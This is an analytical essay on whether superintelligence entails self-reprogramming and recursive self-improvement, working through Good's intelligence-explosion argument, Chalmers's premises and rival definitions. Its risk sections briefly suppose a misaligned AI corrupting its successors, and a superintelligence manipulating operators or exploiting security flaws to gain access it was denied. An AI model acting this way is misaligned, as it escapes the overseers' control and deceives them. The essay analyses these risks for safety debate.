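# Self-reprogramming in artificial superintelligence, and whether recursive self-improvement follows from it

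## The basic terms and why the question matters

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Writers often describe it as a machine that can reprogram itself, and many infer that it would improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human intelligence. They reason that designing AI software is intellectual work, which a superintelligence would do better than people, so it could write a better version of itself. That version could do the same, and so on without end. The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic form of this argument in 1965.

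Some accounts include the ability to self-reprogram in the definition of superintelligence. Lyons-Cunha, in *What Is Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)?*, an explainer on the technology site Built In, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses all human intellect and is "capable of self-improvement". According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, any sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to improve itself. Inferring recursive self-improvement from either account conflates the claim that a superintelligence could change its own program with the claim that doing so would start a cycle of improvements, each helping to produce the next. The second claim needs much more support, because a system might be able to overwrite every file it runs on and still be unable to tell which change would help.

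### What there is to reprogram

In an ordinary program the source code fixes the behaviour, and whoever edits the code has edited the program. A present-day AI is less tidy. Most of its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers inside a neural network that training sets. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and researchers can interpret only parts of what they do. Around and beneath the weights lie other things that a system could in principle rewrite, at very different prices:

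- The scaffold, which engineers also call the harness, is the ordinary software around the model: its standing instructions, its tools, its memory, the rules for when to stop. An agent can edit this in minutes at almost no cost beyond testing the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call such editing "the most concrete form" of an agent rewriting itself. Changes to the scaffold accumulate, whereas a corrected answer is gone when the task ends.
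- The weights change through training. A further round on new examples, known as fine-tuning, can take hours or days on a modest number of chips. Training a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of them. Some experimental systems also adjust their weights during use, but those adjustments last only for the session.
- The training code and data take minutes to edit, but the running model stays exactly as it was until someone spends the computing power to train again. Gains here can be very large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at a factor of 700 by 2026, all of it from better algorithms.
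- The architecture is the plan of the network: which calculations it performs, and in what order. Old weights rarely fit a new plan, so a change usually means training from scratch, after a series of smaller trial networks.
- The chips are the slowest. A new design takes years to reach data centres, and editing files does not make a factory run faster.

So an AI could repeat the loop many times a day if it only rewrote its scaffold, and perhaps a few times a year if each round required a new large model. The time from one system to the next is called the generation time, and it strongly affects how fast self-improvement could proceed.

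*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* argues that many small changes could add up. It distinguishes about thirty sublevels, from hardware up to the master algorithm, and holds that the returns at each shrink logarithmically while gains at different levels might multiply. If they did, a gain of 10 per cent at each of thirty levels would produce about a seventeenfold improvement. But this calculation assumes the levels are independent, and they often aren't. For example, a scaffold that engineers have tuned to one set of weights may work badly with the next.

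### Changing, improving, and getting better at improving

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-changing software into three levels. He uses "self-modification" for changes that don't make a program better, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to escape detection but keeps the same underlying algorithm. A broader definition is more useful, in which a system modifies or reprograms itself when it changes any part of what determines its behaviour, for better or worse.

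Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better by a stated measure. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a solution, score them against a fixed test and keep the best. Such methods tend to find the easy gains early and then slow down. Chen and colleagues also make the measure part of their definition, since without some evaluator there is no fact about whether version two is better than version one. The measure is easy to choose for a program with a single job but hard to choose for a general-purpose AI because, as Yampolskiy observes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

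Recursive self-improvement also requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Suppose a program sorts photographs, and one of its settings controls how strongly it adjusts to each mistake during training. It spends a night trying 100 values of that setting and keeps the best, which lowers its error rate from 10 per cent to 8. This is self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement, because if the program runs the same search the next night, it will find much the same value and gain nothing.

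Suppose the program can also change its search procedure, and it finds one that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next. The new procedure reaches an equally good setting after 20 trials instead of 100. Every later search, including the search for still better search procedures, can then do in a given number of trials what used to take five times as many. The process is recursive because the improvement makes the program better at making the next one.

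This improvement is not guaranteed to continue. The next procedure might need 15 trials and the one after that 14. Yampolskiy gives a similar example of a program that speeds up other programs. If someone applies it to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass, 3 per cent faster on the second, and no faster after a few more. His figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the reasoning is sound. The new version runs faster but can only make the same optimisations as the old one.

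Oddly, Yampolskiy also writes that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. Used as a definition, this settles in advance the disputed question of whether self-improvement speeds up, because any process that slows down no longer counts as recursive. The Alignment Forum wiki has the same problem, since it states that each step will yield "exponentially more improvements" than the one before. A safer, weaker definition is that a process is recursive if each improvement increases the ability to make the next one. This leaves open whether the process speeds up, holds steady or stalls.

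Yampolskiy also says that a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has is not recursively improving; it would have to engineer a faster kind. That seems right as a definition, but purchases still affect the pace of improvement, since a laboratory with twice the chips can run more experiments.

A system built for this purpose is called a "seed AI", a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said in November 1999 he had invented. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a seed AI "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. His default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent, and he advised designers to plan for the possibility that this would take weeks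 or hours.

In that scenario, self-improvement comes first and produces the superintelligence. The popular inference starts with a system that is already superintelligent and concludes that it will improve itself. Evidence for one therefore isn't automatically evidence for the other. A quite limited program might make some progress by rewriting itself, and ordinary human-led research might produce a superintelligence that has never changed its own code.

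The seed AI definition also includes understanding, and a participant in the 1999 discussion immediately asked what it would mean for a program to understand. Yudkowsky's glossary defines this as seeing what a thing is for, what causes its features and how it fits into a larger structure. An AI can hold a complete copy of its own weights without understanding them in this sense. The Alignment Forum wiki lists neural networks among the architectures that would have a harder time improving themselves, because their designers did not build them for that purpose. The leading systems of 2026 are all neural networks. Yudkowsky's picture of a program that reads its source code and writes a better version fits their scaffold and training code fairly well, but it fits their weights poorly.

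### What the "self" is

Yampolskiy pointed out that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" becomes unclear if a system goes through many generations and most of its code is replaced. He half-seriously proposed that RSI should stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", and described the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

A forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates two kinds of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In "hard" RSI, as the opening post calls it, an AI changes its own architecture and becomes more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. In "easy" RSI, AIs replace the human researchers at a company and train the next model from scratch, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. One commenter asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The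 response was that the difference is continuity, meaning whether the information in the old weights survives.

With neural networks, the distinction between editing a system and building a successor is a matter of degree. Further training of the same weights edits the system in place, training from fresh weights builds a successor, and companies do both. The post claims that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment (goals at odds with what people intended), because the AI creates nothing separate from itself. That follows only because the post stipulates that the AI's goals stay the same. A real edit would have to preserve those goals, and a system whose goals were bad to begin with would keep them.

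People and AI agents now work together in laboratories on the next model, which fits neither case. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe the stages of AI's involvement in this work. At first people wrote all the code. Then chatbots supplied snippets, agents began to edit whole files, and by 2026 agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. In a possible last stage, agents would build and train models without people. Recursive improvement therefore need not mean one AI rewriting itself, and Yampolskiy had already allowed for a form in which several AI systems work together.

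It is unclear whether a laboratory has a self to improve. Yampolskiy classes the work of mixed teams as "indirect" recursive improvement but doubts that the term applies, since the human scientists stay as they were. One could reply that the laboratory as a whole is improving, because it makes some of the equipment used to build the next model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that recursion needs varied input, while AI agents are typically many copies running on the same training. Salvaggio compares the result of a closed loop to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The comparison proves little on its own, and a loop that runs real experiments takes in new results each time. But Salvaggio is right that much depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If people choose the problem and the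 answers are marked against an outside test, much of the improving system lies outside the model.

### Rival definitions

By 2026 the term "recursive self-improvement" had spread so widely that Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, preferred to avoid it. Some people, they note, use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in human history. Others reserve it for full automation or for acceleration. The group instead distinguishes four things: feedback loops, the ability of AI to match human researchers at equal cost, self-sustaining acceleration, and an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A company could have AI as good as its researchers and still employ them, or replace them all without any acceleration.

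Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He applies it whether humans do almost all the work or none of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether progress explodes or quickly fizzles out. Anthropic's essay uses the term much more strictly, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

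Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which changes both the system and the standard used to judge improvement. Nearly all the papers they survey describe bounded self-refinement, with an automatic signal guiding the changes and people auditing the outcome. However, they could see only what companies publish about their own practice.

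*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a doctoral-style work, offers another test, which is whether the AI, once created, can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. It argues that AI can meet this test by brute force without being cleverer than its creators. AI-generated data and AI researchers may be worse than their human counterparts, but the supply of data is unlimited and the AI researchers can work without stopping.

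| Definition | What counts | May people take part? | Must progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI helps to make better AI, by editing itself or building a new system | Yes, even if they do most of the work | No |
| Anthropic | An AI designs and develops its own successor | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, open-ended form | A system changes itself and its own standard of improvement | No | No |
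| *Continually self-improving AI* | An AI improves itself better than its creators could | Not after its creation | No |
| Yampolskiy | A system gets better at getting better | Only in the indirect form | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs | Yes, if their labour does not grow | Yes |

The choice of definition determines whether recursive self-improvement has already begun. In mid-2026 AI wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose what to work on. Ord and Anthropic agree about these facts, but they met only Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet".

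### Why it matters

Ord gives four reasons why the process might be extremely dangerous. The most general is that it would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. AI capabilities could advance faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. The size of this imbalance depends on how much of the protective work AI can also speed up. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that capable and well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed, or might even be wise enough to halt development. That would help safety research more than it would help legislatures and courts, whose pace doesn't depend on computing power.

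He also worries that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Ordinary commercial software has no real equivalent, because a faulty program does not usually design its replacement. Favaro and Clark describe an unintentional version of this risk, in which the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one successor to the next, growing more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. The remedy for both is to check each new system using methods the old one has not influenced, which gets harder as people withdraw from the work.

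Larger jumps between models are another danger. When capabilities rise in small steps, society can learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause before much stronger ones arrive. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would remove that opportunity. A company could shrink the jumps by releasing models more often, although people would then have less time to learn from each.

Ord's last reason is that faster research widens the gap between competitors. If research ran at four times its old pace, a rival three months behind would trail by what used to be a year of progress, making it more likely that one competitor wins everything. Companies have begun to voice concerns too. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information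 about it.

Most of these worries depend only on a marked acceleration, so they would remain even if endless improvement proved impossible. Ord suggests that they might justify laws, industry standards or company policies that require close monitoring, limit how much capability may rise in a month, impose pauses at set levels, or ban certain approaches. Any such rule has to specify what it restricts, so the choice of definition matters. A ban on AI that builds its successor with no human involvement would not cover a laboratory where people still pick the research directions and agents do everything else, even if that laboratory were progressing several times faster than its regulators had planned for.

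## Whether the power to reprogram itself defines a superintelligence

The idea of a machine that rewrites its own program is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and at first it had little to do with superintelligence. Turing (1950) raised it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in reply to the objection that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine could help write its own programs or predict the effect of changing its own structure. By observing its own behaviour, it could "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He expected this in the near future and did not count it as a mark of superior intellect. His test of machine intelligence was whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation.

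A year later, in a review of D. R. Hartree's book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, I. J. Good (1951) wrote that the threshold between a machine intellectually inferior to a man and one superior to him would "probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming".

Programming was done slowly by hand at the time. Turing said he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to program a machine for his test. A machine that took over this job would have removed the main obstacle to making it do everything else, so Good's threshold was a reasonable guess. It now looks wrong, because AI writes most of the code at Anthropic without surpassing people in every intellectual field. Good's sentence could still hold if "its own programming" refers to designing its own mind unaided, but then it means little more than that a machine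 surpasses people once it can do the hardest things people do.

### Definitions that include self-improvement

Popular explainers such as Lyons-Cunha's now list "autonomous self-improvement" among the defining traits of superintelligence. An explainer on the technology site TechTarget at first defines superintelligence only by intellectual powers beyond those of humans, but later includes a capacity for self-improvement in a list of characteristics. Neither article gives a reason for including self-improvement.

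*Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication. It calls this a more pragmatic definition of AGI, which usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The wording comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers agreed in 2017 as guidelines for developing advanced AI. Even a simple computer worm can replicate itself, so the wording works better as a guideline than as a definition.

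US legislators disagree about whether to include self-modification in the definition of superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and has at least the potential to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly escape human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, leaves self-modification out. Under that definition, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

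### Definitions by performance alone

Researchers and philosophers mostly define superintelligence by comparing its performance with that of people. Good himself moved toward this kind of definition. In 1951 his threshold was self-programming, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so self-programming became a consequence of meeting the new definition.

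In his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that this definition leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented, and his examples include networked computers and cultured brain tissue, which has no source code to rewrite.

Most later writers rely on Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it in a collection of rival definitions, along with a much higher bar from the philosopher David Chalmers, an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither definition mentions self-modification.

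*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the most concrete definition. It compares superintelligence with large organisations of experts instead of individuals. Its rough yardstick is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks, and work perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the task. The report discusses recursive improvement later, as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence.

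The claim that a superintelligence can reprogram itself could be about what the word "superintelligence" means, about a skill that any superintelligence would have because it surpasses people at programming too, or about how a superintelligence is likely to arise.

### Is reprogramming part of the meaning?

Suppose engineers build a model that outperforms whole research fields at everything from physics to diplomacy, and then make its weights read-only. They lock the scaffold as well, since a model that could rewrite its own instructions would still be reprogramming itself. The model's answers are as good as they were before. If superintelligence required the power to reprogram itself, the model would no longer be superintelligent, even though its output had not changed. This is a strong reason to leave that power out of the definition.

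One objection is that a model that can't change would not stay superintelligent for long. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach, which produces models with frozen weights, won't reach even human-level AGI without additions such as continual learning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a tenth of its total score for storing new long-term memories, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, scored zero on that part. A system that forgot each day's work would probably struggle with a ten-year research project, the kind of task Genewein and colleagues use as their standard.

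But this objection only supports requiring a superintelligence to learn, which is a weaker requirement than reprogramming itself. In 1950, Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Similarly, a system could learn for decades without changing its learning procedure.

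In the broadest sense, every stored memory counts as reprogramming, because it changes what determines the system's behaviour. But in that sense a student who keeps a notebook is also reprogramming herself, and the claim that superintelligence requires reprogramming becomes true but uninteresting.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. By definition, it has the highest possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues place it at the far end of the continuum of intelligence. AIXI learns from everything it observes, but its learning rule never changes. In its standard form, it can't even consider itself part of the world, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI. Later theorists have extended the framework to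 agents that can consider themselves part of the world. AIXI shows that intelligence, as this measure defines it, doesn't require self-modification. But because nobody can build AIXI, it is little evidence of whether a practical system could do without self-modification.

A collective offers another test of whether the power to reprogram itself defines a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Even if none of a million superhuman agents could alter itself or any other, together they might cure diseases and prove theorems far faster than any human institution.

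A collective can change without anyone editing its members. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, a collective superintelligence improves when it gains members or organises them better. If the agents chose their own division of labour, the collective would arguably be reprogramming itself, since the arrangement helps to determine what it does. To rule that out, suppose outside operators also fix the number of agents and how they work together. The collective still outperforms people, so it is a superintelligence by any of the performance definitions.

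The reading-group summary also notes that collectives do best on work that splits into parallel parts. They lose time to communication and can't finish a single long chain of reasoning much faster than one member could. A large group of human-level agents might therefore fall short in some domains. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic, provided that each agent also runs orders of magnitude faster than a person. This dispute doesn't affect the example, because every member in it is superhuman.

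### Is self-modification enough?

The power to reprogram itself would not be enough to make a system superintelligent, since plenty of ordinary software has that power. Few people would say outright that it is enough, but Good's 1951 threshold and the definition of AGI drawn from the Asilomar principles both come close to implying it.

- Malware that scrambles its own code to escape detection changes constantly and gets no better at anything except hiding, and often not even at that.
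- A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile themselves. Developers of the free compiler GCC use this as a check: they build the compiler with an older one, build it again with the result, and then a third time. The second and third versions should be identical. The compiler has processed its entire source code and produced a working copy of itself, with no new ideas in it.
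- A program that evolves through a genetic algorithm might find excellent routes for delivery vans after a million changes to its own code, and still be useless for anything else. Its judgement also comes from outside. Turing, who proposed breeding "child machines" in a similar way, assigned the role of natural selection to the experimenter.

A harder case is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than its network alone would have chosen, and trained the network on the results. The improved network then made the search stronger, so each gain helped to produce the next. AlphaZero improved itself to a superhuman level this way, but only at board games, and Genewein and colleagues exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain. It also never changed its learning procedure, which people had written.

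So the ability to reprogram itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be superintelligent. A definition could still require it alongside superhuman performance, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. Legislators might have good reasons to single out systems that meet both requirements, since they may be harder to control. But these systems would be a dangerous subset of superintelligences, and a name such as "self-modifying superintelligence" would describe them better.

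### Does the skill follow?

The case that reprogramming follows from superintelligence is much stronger. A system that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at programming AI, so it could improve a system of its kind better than human developers could. Bostrom reasons the same way about invention in general in his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), where he writes that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are.

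This argument has a small gap. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but those of Bostrom and of Genewein and colleagues cover "virtually all" domains, so AI research could be an exception. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because AI research draws on mathematics, programming and experimental design, which are all useful in other fields. Developers might deliberately keep the relevant knowledge out of a system's training, but a system that could outperform a whole scientific field would have a fair chance of rediscovering it.

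A larger gap is that outperforming people at AI research doesn't guarantee that anyone, however clever, can make the next system much better. If the yardstick's tens of thousands of experts spent ten years improving machine learning, starting with 2010 technology, they would do roughly what the field actually did between 2010 and 2020, when it went from small image classifiers to the language model GPT-3. A superintelligence would have to beat that record, perhaps in a single year. That would take enormous skill at making progress from where people stood in 2010. But the superintelligence would start from its own design, which would already be far ahead of anything from 2020, and the next improvement might be much harder to find. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion therefore needs further premises.

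### Skill, opportunity and insight

Even an AI that excels at programming AI systems needs access and computing resources to reprogram itself. A superintelligence might know which training run would improve it but lack permission to launch it. It might be able to read its weights but not change them, or have full access but no spare chips. These limits come from its situation, and they can change overnight while its abilities stay the same.

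The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers AI that exhibits the required characteristics or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. A model that lacks only permission to edit its own files would presumably count, since an engineer could grant that permission in minutes. If the model instead lacked a year's worth of computing power, "easily" would be hard to defend, and a company could argue that its superhuman system was outside the definition. The company couldn't argue this under the Sanders–Casar wording, because superhuman performance is enough to meet that definition.

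A system's skill can affect its opportunity to reprogram itself. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely effective at persuading and manipulating people, so it might talk its operators into giving it access. It might also find a security flaw that lets it gain access without their permission. A locked file is therefore weaker protection against a superintelligence than against an ordinary program. Computing power is a firmer limit, because a system that breaks into a data centre can use only the chips already there.

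Self-reprogramming may also require insight into how the system itself works, which intelligence does not automatically provide. People think all their lives without learning through introspection that they have neurons. Good (1962) seems to have recognised the problem. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton" and educating it. People would have to teach it "its own construction" before asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and his account does not suggest that the machine would know more.

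Digital systems have one advantage over brains here because a complete description of them exists. Genewein and colleagues call this perhaps the most distinctive characteristic of AI. But for a neural network, that description consists mostly of the weights, and a system can have a copy of its weights without understanding them. A superintelligence would be better than people at interpreting weights, as at other research, but people are currently poor at it, so surpassing them would not require much.

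How much insight a system needs into itself depends on the change it is making. To edit a particular belief or habit directly, it would have to know which weights encode it and what else depends on them. Training a successor requires much less insight. Human developers improve their models by changing the data, the training method or the size of the network and testing what comes out, with only a partial understanding of the result. A superintelligence could do the same. At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues describe Gödel machines, theoretical programs that make only provably optimal changes to themselves, as requiring complete self-knowledge.

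### Is it a likely route?

The remaining possibility is that superintelligence will probably arise through self-reprogramming. Many writers who leave self-reprogramming out of their definitions include it in their accounts of how superintelligence could arise. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines superintelligence as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and discusses recursive self-improvement only when modelling how such an AI might arise and seize control. Vallotton (2025), in *Superintelligence*, a trend analysis for Switzerland's Cyber-Defence Campus, also defines superintelligence by performance and lists methods of self-improvement among the technologies that lead to it. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom described a self-improving seed AI as "one type of scenario".

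Genewein and colleagues consider routes to superintelligence other than recursive improvement: further growth in computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; and large groups of cooperating agents. People could direct all of these without any AI rewriting itself. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) discusses copying a human brain into software, and suggests that the most attractive path might be to enhance human biological intelligence first, so that cleverer people build the machines.

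These routes can also combine, which makes it hard to say how likely any one of them is. For example, companies that add computing power also use AI to write their research code. Even the recursive pathway involves less reprogramming than its name implies. Genewein and colleagues include three mechanisms in it: AI that writes better code and designs for the next system, AI whose papers, proofs and tools become training data for later models, and groups of agents that become more efficient by specialising. Only the first involves changing the program as Good or Turing would have understood it. AlphaZero is an example of the second, because it learned from games it had generated while its design stayed fixed.

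A superintelligence's history doesn't determine whether it can reprogram itself now. Developers might prevent further changes to a system that became superintelligent by rewriting itself, and a system built entirely by people might be able to rewrite itself from the start. Whether self-reprogramming is the most likely route to superintelligence depends on technology and costs, not on the definition of superintelligence.

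### What a definition can't supply

Someone could define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people and improves itself recursively, but this definition would not show that any real machine will improve itself recursively. Similarly, an investor could define a "superfund" as one that beats all its rivals and doubles in value every year. Superfunds would then double every year by definition, but this would be no reason to expect a fund that had just beaten its rivals to do so.

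The same substitution is easy to miss in writing about AI. Lyons-Cunha's article describes self-improvement as a defining trait, says it lets the system enhance its algorithms "exponentially", and infers from the system's "self-improving nature" that its potential benefits are "quite literally limitless". The article offers no evidence that a system able to improve itself would do so exponentially or without limit. Experts' terms can also blur the distinction between an ability and its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sensibly treats recursive self-improvement as a separate forecasting target, but describes it as the ability to automate nearly all of AI research and development, "thereby accelerating capability gains". Automation might well speed up progress, but forecasters have to measure the two separately to find out whether it does.

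*A Definition of AGI* avoids the difficulty by defining "recursive AI" and superintelligence separately and treating the idea that one could lead to the other as a further claim. Two people who use the terms this way can agree that a machine is superintelligent and still disagree about whether it will improve itself. Their disagreement would be about whether the machine can recognise a better version of itself, whether it would want to become one, and how much each round of changes would improve it.

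## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

People who infer that a superintelligence would keep improving itself usually rely, knowingly or not, on a three-sentence argument that Good made in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people would fall far behind.

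Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's passage is simple, but it leaves out several steps that a proof would need. Gizmodo, a technology site, nonetheless describes it as "a simple and elegant proof".

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies one missing step, from designing better machines than people can to designing a machine better than itself. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can build one more intelligent than the best people could build. If people built the machine itself, it is no more intelligent than the best they could build, so it can build one more intelligent than itself. This reasoning covers only the first machine, because the second was designed by a machine. The series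 continues only if each machine is a better designer than the one before it. Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit.

Even the first round assumes that a better machine is possible. Some tasks limit how much extra intelligence can help. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much cleverer than the other. Good also compared his machine with individual people, but teams design modern AI systems, so a machine could outdo every engineer individually and still make slower progress than thousands of them working together. He also didn't say how much better each machine would be than the last, how long it would take to build, or why the previous machine would build it.

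Self-reprogramming isn't part of Good's argument, since his machine designs other machines. Retellings often change this. Scientific American describes Good's idea as the claim that any system intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce a series of ever smarter versions. That condition is much easier to meet than Good's. Agents in 2026 already rewrite their own scaffolds, and the magazine notes that there are self-improving programs in narrow domains but no runaway ones.

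### Three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say exactly where it fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
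3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't require sudden progress. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Since he wrote, objections to this premise have weakened more than objections to the others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could reproduce human cognitive activity. That position is much harder to defend now that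 neural networks on ordinary chips do hours of research work at a stretch. These networks still have weaknesses, especially in learning continually from experience, but the weaknesses look more like engineering problems than proofs of impossibility. When he wrote, Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction makes intelligent beings, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. He argued that machine learning is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. Progress over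 the following sixteen years supported his argument, at least up to the level the field has reached.

AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, learned Go without using any human games, and within days it beat the earlier versions that had defeated the world's best players. It is a counterexample to the possible objection that today's models can't surpass humans because they learn largely by imitating human writing. However, much intellectual work lacks Go's exact rules and undisputed winner.

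The third premise takes the argument from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence, and people no longer take part in the process. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, and that every later machine exceeds its own creator by at least that amount. Enough such steps must reach any given level of intelligence. The logic is sound, but it is an open question why each machine should be able to take a step as large as the last.

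### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design will be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. The tenth generation reaches 2.6, the twenty-fifth 10.8, and the forty-ninth passes 100. If nothing interferes, the series has no upper limit.

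Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on. The machines reach 1.1, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199 times the starting level, and the series levels off near 1.21. So the claim that each machine can design a better machine doesn't imply an explosion, because the improvements can continue for ever without passing a fixed limit.

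Shrinking gains need not level off, however, but the growth can still be too slow to matter. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second gains half as much as the first, the third gains a third as much as the first, and so on. The total grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions rule this out, since each generation must beat the last by a fixed minimum. That is a fair reply to the objection as McDermott put it, but it leaves open whether such a generation will always follow. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

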